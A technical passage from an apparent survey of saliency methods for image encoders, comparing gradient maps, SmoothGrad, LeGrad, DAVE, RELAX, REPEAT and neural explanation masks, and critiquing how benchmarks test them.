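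In the benchmark of Nishankar and colleagues, SmoothGrad made class maps less erratic but more diffuse. A score for how much a map changes when the image changes slightly fell from 0.77 to 0.24 on ResNet-50 and from 2.69 to 0.70 on ViT-B/16. A sparseness score, which is higher for more concentrated maps, also fell, from 0.46 to 0.34 on ResNet-50 and from 0.64 to 0.41 on ViT-B/16.

Wickstrøm and colleagues extend SmoothGrad to representations by putting their signed mean $S$ in place of the class map:

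$$\hat S(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} S(x + \varepsilon_i)$$

Because the signed mean is a plain average, the formula gives the same map as smoothing each dimension's gradient over the copies first and then taking the signed mean. Two dimensions still cancel at a pixel if their smoothed gradients have opposite signs there.

Pixel 1 of the four-pixel example has the derivatives (4, −4, 4, −4). If they are (5, −3, 4, −4) in one noisy copy and (3, −5, 4, −4) in another, the signed means are 0.5 and −0.5, which average to 0. Smoothing removes the small random error but leaves the pixel with the lowest possible score, although it has the largest derivatives in the image.

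Smoothing does not help in the noise model either. If the derivatives are the same in all copies, averaging changes nothing. If they are independent from copy to copy, every score shrinks by the same factor on average, and the variation is still 76%. Smoothing helps only if the derivatives consistently tend toward one sign despite the fluctuations. This fits the benchmark results of Wickstrøm and colleagues, where smoothing brought no consistent improvement.

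To reduce the noise without cancellation, a program has to smooth each dimension separately before combining the dimensions, for instance by taking the gradient norm. With 50 copies and 2,048 dimensions, this takes 102,400 backward passes. The earlier random-weights estimate reduces the number to 10,000 if the program uses each of 200 draws on all 50 copies.

A faster variant draws new weights and new noise for every pass and averages the squared results. It needs only about as many passes as the unsmoothed norm, but because it squares before averaging over the noisy copies, fluctuations in the derivatives add to a pixel's score instead of averaging out. A pixel whose derivatives vary widely therefore gets a high score even if their average is zero.

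### Patch grids in vision transformers

Gradient maps of vision transformers often contain a visible grid. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) compares gradient maps from two ResNets and a ViT-B/16 after the same additional training, and only the transformer's maps consistently show a pattern of squares. These maps are SmoothGrad averages over 20 noisy copies of the image, so SmoothGrad does not remove the grid.

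The squares are the patches into which the transformer cuts the image. It flattens each patch $x_k$ of 16 × 16 pixels into a list of 768 colour values and multiplies the list by a learned matrix $E$ to get the vector $z_k$ that the rest of the network processes. By the chain rule, the part of the Jacobian that belongs to patch $k$ is

$$\frac{\partial h}{\partial x_k} = \frac{\partial h}{\partial z_k}\,E$$

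The first factor can change abruptly from one patch to the next, which creates visible borders. The matrix $E$ is the same for all patches, so if its weights are small for pixels near the edge of a patch, those pixels will tend to get low scores in every patch of every photograph. All the rows of the Jacobian pass through the same $E$, so switching from the signed mean to the norm does not remove the pattern. Shifting the photograph a few pixels sideways is a simple test for this pattern, because the objects move and the grid stays in place.

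Other transformers add different patterns to the map. In Swin, for example, patches exchange information only within local windows, and Nishankar and colleagues note that the map can show traces of the window borders.

One remedy is to give up on detail below the size of a patch. Bousselham, Boggust and colleagues (2024), in *LeGrad*, differentiate with respect to the attention maps, the tables of weights that determine how much each patch draws on every other patch. At each layer, their method works as follows:

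1. Average the vectors of all the patches and the class token, and compute a score from the result.
2. Take the gradient of this score with respect to the layer's attention map and set negative values to zero.
3. Average over the attention heads and over the receiving patches, which leaves one value per source patch.

LeGrad then averages the layers and rescales the result to between 0 and 1. For a ViT-B/16, the map has 14 × 14 values, so it can't show texture within a patch. LeGrad also suppresses the very high weights that raw attention maps often give to a few background patches. Those patches behave much the same whatever the score is, so their gradients are small.

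With CLIP-type encoders, LeGrad's score is the dot product of the image's representation and a caption's, so the method works for representations as well as classes. On an open version of CLIP, its maps overlapped with the true object outlines by 58.7%, against 47.5% for the next best method. Like guided backpropagation, LeGrad removes negative gradients during the calculation, so running it once on the average of the dimensions differs from running it on each dimension and averaging the maps.

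Wróbel, Gairola and colleagues (2026), in *DAVE*, keep the full resolution and try to remove the grid. They start from the observation that a transformer layer multiplies its input by weights that themselves depend on the input. In one dimension, such a layer is $F(x) = a(x)\,x$, with the derivative

$$F'(x) = a(x) + a'(x)\,x$$

The second term can be large even if $a$ barely changes. For $a(x) = 1 + 0.01\sin(1000x)$, the first term is always between 0.99 and 1.01, but near $x = 1$ the second varies between about −10 and 10. DAVE drops the second term in every layer by treating attention weights, normalisation factors and similar quantities as constants during the backward pass.

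DAVE reduces the remaining grid by making 50 versions of the image, each rotated by a random angle of up to 20 degrees with a little noise added, and computing a map for each. It then rotates the maps back and averages them. Rotating them back realigns the features of the photograph but leaves the grid at a different angle in each map, so averaging blurs the grid out. Finally, DAVE multiplies the result by the pixel values.

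Wróbel and colleagues tested DAVE on class scores, including those of a transformer trained with DINO, a self-supervised method. On that network, 83.4% of DAVE's total score fell inside the box around the object, compared with 82.3% for LeGrad, 70.9% for SmoothGrad and 70.0% for the gradient multiplied by the image. On a second test of localisation, DAVE had the highest score of seven methods (51.3%) and LeGrad the lowest (29.0%). An older method that propagates relevance scores through the layers scored nearly as high as DAVE on both tests, with 81.6% and 50.0%.

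DAVE assumes a single output number, so using it on a representation still requires choosing which number to explain. The signed mean of the components would remain a poor choice, because layer normalisation subtracts that mean even when the normalisation factors are treated as constants. With equal gains, the signed mean's map would therefore still be blank.

DAVE may help with label-free importance when the encoder's last step scales the representation to a fixed length, which makes the ordinary map vanish. DAVE holds the scaling factor constant, so its map need not vanish. But the term this drops is part of how the encoder responds to a small change, so a DAVE map no longer measures that response.

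Grad-CAM also works on patches, but there is no standard way to apply it to a transformer. *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers* (Wall, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 175 papers that use Grad-CAM or related methods on such networks. Most do not fully describe how they adapted the method. The missing details include which layer's vectors they used, which output they differentiated and how they combined the attention heads. Each of these choices can change the map.

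## How to test a saliency map of a representation

Two maps of the same photograph can disagree completely, and a user cannot tell by looking at them which one describes the encoder. Several tests can help, though each covers only part of the question. It makes sense to start with the test that needs the least computation, which is one extra map, and to end with the comparison against labelled objects, because its results are the easiest to misread.

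### Does the map depend on the weights and the image?

One test is to replace the encoder's trained weights with random numbers, compute the map again and compare it with the original. If the two look alike, the map reflects the photograph or the network's architecture, not what the network has learned. Adebayo and colleagues introduced this check for class maps in 2018 as the model parameter randomisation test. Møller, Ibragimov and Igel ran it on four ImageNet classifiers in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) and computed the rank correlation between the maps before and after randomisation. A method passes if the correlation is near zero. Plain class saliency scored 0.075 and integrated gradients 0.016, so both depend heavily on the weights. Guided backpropagation needs this check more than most methods because its maps can be little more than copies of the photograph's edges.

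The map should also change when the image does. Bertolini and colleagues measure this with their noise score, which compares the map $A(x)$ of a photograph with the map of an image made of random pixel values:

$$N = \operatorname{mean}_p \left| A_p(x) - A_p(x_{\text{noise}}) \right|$$

The score is 0 for identical maps and at most 1, because both maps are stretched to run from 0 to 1. In the four-pixel example, the mean absolute value stretches to (1, 0.25, 0.25, 0). If a noise image gave (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), the differences would be 0.5, 0.25, 0.75 and 0, and the score would be their mean, 0.375. Bertolini and colleagues also compute the score between two noise images as a reference.

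They compared trained and untrained versions of ResNet18 on 50 images, computing maps at each layer and using mean absolute values to merge both channels and dimensions. The attribution methods behaved quite differently:

| Method | Trained and untrained networks |
|---|---|
| Plain gradients | Clearly different scores, even in early layers |
| Gradients multiplied by activations | Similar scores in early layers, different in deeper ones |
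| Grad-CAM | Different scores only in very deep layers |

Multiplying gradients by activations brings in the image's own values, which can hide the effect of training near the input. Plain gradients avoid this, but with them the trained network's score between a photograph and noise was less distinct from its score between two noise images. Bertolini and colleagues conclude that plain gradients are more sensitive to the weights than to the image. A user should therefore compare the maps of a few unrelated photographs as well as randomising the weights.

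In a second experiment, Bertolini and colleagues randomised one layer of ResNet18 at a time and left the others unchanged. The noise score, averaged over layers and 25 images, had a rank correlation of 0.91 with the randomised network's top-1 accuracy (the correct class comes first) and 0.89 with its top-5 accuracy (the correct class is among the first five). This shows that the maps depend on what the network learned in training.

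The correlations make the evidence look stronger than it is, because most of the damaged networks had almost no accuracy left. Of the twelve networks listed, the intact one had a top-1 accuracy of 74.2%, and randomising layer 12, 17 or 14 reduced this to 63.7%, 30.0% or 4.3% respectively. The other eight were all below 2%. A rank correlation gives the order among those eight as much weight as the drop from 74% to 30%.

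The noise score also depends on how dense the maps are. Two unrelated maps that are almost entirely dark differ very little at most pixels, so they get a low score. Comparing an encoder with its own randomised version under the same aggregation avoids most of this problem, but comparing the variance with the mean absolute value does not. No version of the score measures whether the highlighted pixels are the right ones. A map that always marked the bottom of the photograph for a trained encoder, and something else for noise, would get a good score.

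### Does masking the top pixels move the representation?

To test the pixels themselves, a user can remove the highest-scoring ones and see how far the representation moves. Crabbé and van der Schaar call this distance the latent shift. If $\bar x$ is a baseline image and the mask $m$ is 0 at the $M$ highest-scoring pixels and 1 elsewhere, the shift is

$$\left\lVert f(x) - f\big(m \odot x + (1-m) \odot \bar x\big) \right\rVert$$

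where $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. The test needs no labels and no classifier, unlike the insertion and deletion scores described earlier, and it uses the encoder that the map is supposed to explain.

Crabbé and van der Schaar ran it on three encoders. One came from an autoencoder that removes noise from handwritten digits (MNIST), one from an autoencoder for heartbeat recordings (ECG5000), and one was a ResNet-18 trained with SimCLR on small photographs (CIFAR-10). For the heartbeats, they masked time steps instead of pixels. They used the label-free target $\langle h, f(\tilde x)\rangle$ with several attribution methods. For all three encoders, the shift rose steeply over the first few masked features, then more slowly, and was clearly larger than when they masked features at random. Integrated gradients gave the largest shifts for every encoder.

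So the label-free maps find features that matter to the encoder. But the experiment did not include the signed mean or the gradient norm, so it can't be used to rank aggregation rules. Random pixels are a weak baseline. A map computed from a different photograph would be a stronger one, because it would share the tested map's texture and its tendency to highlight the middle of the picture.

The choice of baseline can decide which map wins. Take the four-pixel encoder with brightness values (0.1, 0.5, 0.5, 0.8), as before, and assume that its Jacobian stays constant. Masking a single pixel then moves the representation by the gradient norm of that pixel times the change in brightness:

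| Baseline | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black (0) | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Average grey (0.475) | 3.0 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |
| White (1) | 7.2 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |

The gradient norm ranks pixel 1 highest and the signed mean ranks pixel 2 highest. With a black baseline, the signed mean therefore scores better on the test for the top pixel, even though the encoder is most sensitive to pixel 1. With the other two baselines, it scores much worse. Neither map is wrong, because a gradient describes the effect of changing a pixel slightly, while the test measures the effect of removing it. Integrated gradients compare the image with a baseline, as the test does, which probably helps them.

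The test is worth running with at least two baselines, and a difference between maps is worth trusting only if it appears with all of them. The measure of distance should also match the encoder's use. For a search program that ranks images by cosine similarity, the fall in cosine similarity is a better measure than the length of the shift, which also counts changes that only make $h$ longer or shorter.

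### How RELAX works

The most detailed comparison of gradient maps with another method for representations comes from Wickstrøm and colleagues, who developed the masking method RELAX. It computes a map as follows:

1. Fill a 7 × 7 grid with random zeros and ones, enlarge it smoothly to a little more than the size of the image, and crop it at a random position to 224 × 224 pixels.
2. Multiply the image by this mask, which sets some regions to zero and leaves others visible.
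3. Encode the masked image as $\bar h_n$ and compute its cosine similarity $s(h, \bar h_n)$ to the representation of the full image.
4. Repeat this for 3,000 masks. Score each pixel by the average similarity, giving more weight to masks in which the pixel was visible:

$$R_{ij} = \frac{\sum_n s(h, \bar h_n)\, M_{ij}(n)}{\sum_n M_{ij}(n)}$$

Here $M_{ij}(n)$ is the value of mask $n$ at pixel $(i,j)$, between 0 and 1. If the representation stays close to the original whenever the dog's head is visible, the head gets a high score. The method needs no gradient, so it works for any function that turns an image into a vector.

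Wickstrøm and colleagues derive how many masks are needed for an error below $t$ with probability at least $1 - \delta$:

$$N \ge \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2t^2}$$

They write that 3,000 masks keep the error below 0.01 with a probability of 0.99. Their formula requires about 26,500 masks for that, and 3,000 masks only keep the error below 0.03 with that probability. This mistake may matter little, since the error they measured on ten photographs was much lower than the formula allows.

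RELAX can rank pixels quite differently from every gradient rule so far. Suppose the four-pixel encoder has $h = (3, 1, 2, 1)$ and a constant Jacobian, so that a black image gives (1.6, 0.4, 1.6, 1.4). For simplicity, let each mask cover whole pixels, with every combination equally likely:

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed mean | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Gradient norm | 8 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
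| $J^\top h$ | 12 | 7 | 1 | 0 |
| RELAX | 0.976 | 0.972 | 0.989 | 0.969 |

Pixel 3 has the highest score because keeping it visible does the most to preserve the direction of $h$. Pixel 1 scores lower because it is already nearly black, so masking it changes little. Pixel 2 scores lower because much of its effect is on the length of $h$, which cosine similarity ignores. Pixel 4 has no effect on the encoder, but its score is 0.969, the average similarity over all masks. A RELAX score is therefore meaningful only relative to the other scores in the same map.

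The similarities also vary from mask to mask. Wickstrøm and colleagues use this variation to measure uncertainty, and a variant called U-RELAX sets a pixel's score to zero if its uncertainty is above the median for the image.

### Does the map find objects?

Wickstrøm and colleagues compared RELAX with three gradient baselines, which all average over the dimensions and keep the signs. They used three ResNet-50 encoders, one from a classifier, one from SimCLR, and one from SwAV, a self-supervised method that matches altered copies of an image to a set of learned prototypes.

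Their main localisation test was the pointing game, which counts a hit if the highest-scoring pixel of a map lies on an object. A representation has no class of interest, so they merged all labelled objects in a photograph into one target. The table gives the percentage of hits on 1,000 photographs each from two standard collections, PASCAL VOC and MS COCO (VOC / COCO):

| Method | Supervised | SimCLR | SwAV |
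|---|---|---|---|
| Signed mean | 67.1 / 82.8 | 59.9 / 75.9 | 60.0 / 76.3 |
| With SmoothGrad | 62.8 / 79.5 | 60.1 / 75.9 | 59.8 / 76.4 |
| With guided backpropagation | 66.6 / 82.9 | 58.4 / 73.3 | 59.5 / 75.8 |
| RELAX | 72.6 / 86.6 | 68.7 / 85.2 | 67.8 / 84.7 |

RELAX scores highest in every column, 4 to 9 points above the best gradient map. It also scores highest on two other measures, which use larger sets of high-scoring pixels. One of them, relevance rank accuracy, takes as many top-scoring pixels as the target contains and computes the share that lie inside the target. On VOC with the supervised encoder, this share was 46.8% for the signed mean and 56.4% for RELAX.

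Small differences between scores in the table mean little. The reported variation between the three runs is zero for all the gradient methods, which suggests that the runs used the same photographs, so the reported variation probably doesn't include the effect of which photographs were chosen. With 1,000 photographs, a score near 65% has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so RELAX's lead is probably real, but the difference between 59.9 and 60.1 is not informative.

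The pointing game is also a poor test for speckle, because it depends only on the location of the highest-scoring pixel. In the noise model from the previous section, the signed mean gives a badly speckled map, but if the object fills a quarter of the image, the highest score falls on the object more than 99% of the time, because extreme values are much more common there. Relevance rank accuracy in the same model is only about 37%, compared with 25% by chance. So speckle alone is unlikely to explain why real gradient maps miss so often in the pointing game. Their peaks may fall on background that the encoder really is sensitive to, or where its derivatives happen to share a sign.

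Wickstrøm and colleagues also computed a monotonicity score, which is meant to show whether high-scoring pixels matter to a classifier. It is the correlation between the sizes of the scores and the uncertainty in the classifier's probability estimates. Their values, in per cent, are:

| Method | Supervised | SimCLR | SwAV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed mean | 12.8 | 14.8 | 14.6 |
| With SmoothGrad | 15.4 | 14.3 | 14.0 |
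| With guided backpropagation | 15.3 | 15.3 | 14.2 |
| RELAX | 18.3 | 20.2 | 21.3 |
| U-RELAX | 23.6 | 22.9 | 18.3 |

Finally, they showed 13 people ten photographs, each with six maps in random order, and asked them to choose one map for each photograph. Of the 130 votes, 79 went to RELAX, 29 to U-RELAX, 9 to the signed mean, 8 to guided backpropagation, 4 to SmoothGrad and 1 to a map of random noise. Some participants said they preferred maps that covered the object to those that followed its edges.

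### Why the comparison does not settle the matter

RELAX and the gradient baselines use different techniques and also explain different quantities. RELAX explains the direction of $h$, while the signed mean explains total activation. If direction depends more on the objects than total activation does, even a perfect method for explaining total activation could score worse than a rough one for explaining direction.

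A fairer comparison would give both techniques the same target. One could either compute the gradient norm of the unit-length representation and blur it to the resolution of the RELAX masks, or keep the masks but score each masked image by the average component of its representation. Wickstrøm and colleagues tried neither, and they did not test the mean absolute value, the variance or the label-free target. Their results are evidence against the signed mean, but they do not show how RELAX would compare with a gradient method that avoids cancellation.

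The monotonicity scores have a different problem. Wickstrøm and colleagues used AlexNet, an older classifier, to measure how much the pixels matter, although the maps explain three ResNet-50 encoders. A map that correctly showed SimCLR's reliance on some texture would score lower if AlexNet ignored that texture. Training a simple classifier on top of each encoder would have tested the encoder itself. Similar scores can also fail to distinguish between methods. In the benchmark of class maps by Nishankar and colleagues, a related measure called faithfulness correlation ranged only from −0.07 to 0.09 across all methods and networks, while its standard deviation across images was above 0.2. The differences between methods were not statistically significant (p = 0.57).

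The localisation table lacks a simple baseline, such as always choosing the centre of the image. Photographers tend to put objects in the middle, and merging all the labelled objects makes the target larger, so this baseline could score well. Nishankar and colleagues found that a random point fell inside the box around the object 61% of the time on their ImageNet photographs, while plain class saliency on the vision transformer ViT-B/16 reached only 65%. When they replaced the boxes with exact outlines and measured the share of the total score inside, Grad-CAM's result on the network Swin-B fell from 100% to 51%. A random map would get 18% by that measure. These figures do not carry over to VOC or COCO, but without a similar baseline a reader cannot tell whether 59.9% is a modest success or no better than guessing the centre.

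Even with a good baseline, localisation does not test whether a map is correct, because an encoder may represent the background. For example, Wickstrøm and colleagues applied RELAX to the histogram of oriented gradients, an older technique that describes an image by the directions of its edges. In a photograph of a cat on a staircase, the map highlighted much of a cord along the stairs. That is plausible for a technique based on edges, and a map that highlighted only the cat would have been wrong. Similarly, the lower scores of SimCLR and SwAV in the pointing game may reflect what those encoders use.

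Localisation is more informative when the user knows where the evidence should be. Wickstrøm, Østmo and colleagues (2022), in *A clinically motivated self-supervised approach for content-based image retrieval*, apply RELAX to encoders used to retrieve similar CT scans of the liver. They note that earlier researchers found a medical network relying on markers and artefacts in X-ray images. A map that misses the organ is therefore a reason to examine the encoder, provided the map has already passed the weight and masking tests.

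In the user study, participants instead chose the map that agreed best with "how you would explain the important content in the given image", which they could do correctly without considering the encoder. Wickstrøm and colleagues acknowledge that the study was small, that most participants came from one country and that participants had to choose exactly one map even if they disliked all six.

### REPEAT and the uncertainty of a map

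*REPEAT* (Wickstrøm, Brüsch and colleagues, 2024), a later method from the same research group, is based on the observation that a pixel's score can vary and still be clearly high. In the paper's example, any score above 2 counts as important, so pixels scoring 5.6 ± 0.1 and 5.6 ± 1.2 are both almost certainly important, even though the second score is less precise. REPEAT computes ten RELAX maps, each with fresh masks, and marks the pixels in each map that score above that map's average. From these marks it estimates the probability $p$ that a pixel is important, and takes $p(1-p)$ as the uncertainty.

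The estimate of $p$ is the share of maps in which the pixel passes, with each pass weighted by the pixel's score divided by the highest score in that map. A pixel that always passes with half the top score therefore gets $p = 0.5$ and the greatest possible uncertainty, even though the result is the same in all ten maps. This effect may be small when RELAX is the underlying method, because RELAX scores can lie close together, as in the four-pixel example.

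The paper includes a version of the randomisation test, which compares the entropy of a map before and after the weights are replaced with random ones. High entropy means that the values spread evenly over the image, so the entropy should rise when the network knows nothing. A positive result is a pass. These are the results on VOC:

| Encoder | REPEAT | RELAX | Plain gradients | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
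|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.48 | −0.08 | −0.16 | −0.17 | −0.23 |
| ViT | 0.13 | −0.07 | −0.10 | −0.19 | −0.10 |

Only REPEAT passes the randomisation test, and the results on COCO are nearly the same. These scores describe the uncertainty maps, not the saliency maps themselves, so they don't show that gradient maps of representations fail the test. To make an uncertainty map for a gradient method, the researchers made ten copies of each photograph, set about half of the input values in each copy to zero at random, and took the standard deviation of the ten resulting maps. An encoder may behave very differently on these damaged copies than on the original.

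The results don't apply to the signed mean either, because the gradient baselines use the label-free target. The ViT's representation is the class token. If it was taken after the final layer normalisation, its length hardly varies and the label-free gradient is nearly zero, as explained earlier, so those baselines had little gradient signal to use.

A further test measured whether uncertainty is higher for satellite images than for ordinary photographs, which resemble the training data more closely. The score is 1 if the uncertainty separates the two groups perfectly in the expected direction, 0.5 if it does no better than chance, and 0 if it separates them perfectly in the opposite direction. With VOC photographs and ResNet-50, REPEAT scored 1.000, integrated gradients 0.998, plain gradients 0.797 and RELAX 0.000. RELAX's uncertainty separated the groups as well as REPEAT's did, but it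 was lower for the satellite images, so using high uncertainty as a warning of unfamiliar images would be misleading.

### Neural explanation masks

RELAX encodes 3,000 masked images for every map, which is too slow for many uses. In *Finding NEM-U*, Møller, Igel and colleagues (2024) train a second network to produce the map directly. This network takes features from the frozen encoder's layers and outputs a mask for the image. During training, the masked image is encoded and compared with the original representation, so the network learns to keep the parts of an image that the representation depends on. Once trained, it needs no gradients or repeated masking. In the paper's experiments, it was faster than the best existing methods and gave simpler maps, while localisation stayed high.

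The maps also differed between encoders. In one example with animals, the map for a supervised encoder concentrated on the ears and face, and the map for DINO covered whole animals. The maps for SwAV and SimCLR included the background, and SimCLR's included more of it. This fits the idea that self-supervised encoders score lower in the pointing game partly because they use more of the scene.

Møller, Ibragimov and Igel, whose randomisation results are described at the start of this section, have since developed a version called Ra-NEM. It learns to rank all the pixels, whereas the earlier masks only separate important pixels from unimportant ones. The second network is trained to preserve the encoder's output when only the top $k$ pixels remain, with a new random $k$ each time. Averaged over all values of $k$, this objective is the insertion score, so Ra-NEM directly optimises a measure that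 other methods use only for evaluation.

It duly does well on that measure. Møller and colleagues subtract the deletion score from the insertion score and average over four ImageNet classifiers:

| Method | Insertion minus deletion | Seconds per map |
|---|---|---|
| Ra-NEM | 0.494 | 0.004 |
| RISE (random masking) | 0.422 | 12.8 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.374 | 0.092 |
| Plain class saliency | 0.294 | 0.008 |

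A high score on the measure used for training is weak evidence that a map is right. A somewhat more independent test measures how much of the image must be blacked out, in the order given by the map, before the classifier changes its prediction. For ResNet-50, this was 17% with Ra-NEM, 24% with RISE and 31% with integrated gradients. But on VGG16, an older convolutional network, Ra-NEM ranked only fifth on insertion minus deletion.

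All of these experiments use saliency maps that explain class scores. The training objective would also work for a representation if the similarity between two representations replaced the class probability, but the paper does not test this. Results for one kind of network may not hold for another. Nishankar and colleagues used the pointing game to rank methods for class maps on eight networks, and the average rank correlation between pairs of networks was only 0.35.

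A trained masking network also makes the randomisation test harder to interpret. A network that used the encoder's features only to outline objects would pass the test, because random features would ruin the outlines. Ra-NEM passes, with a correlation of 0.051 between the maps before and after randomisation. Møller and colleagues take this as evidence that its network has learned more than how to outline objects, but the result doesn't rule that out. A stricter check would retrain the masking network on the randomised encoder and see whether it still outlines the same objects.
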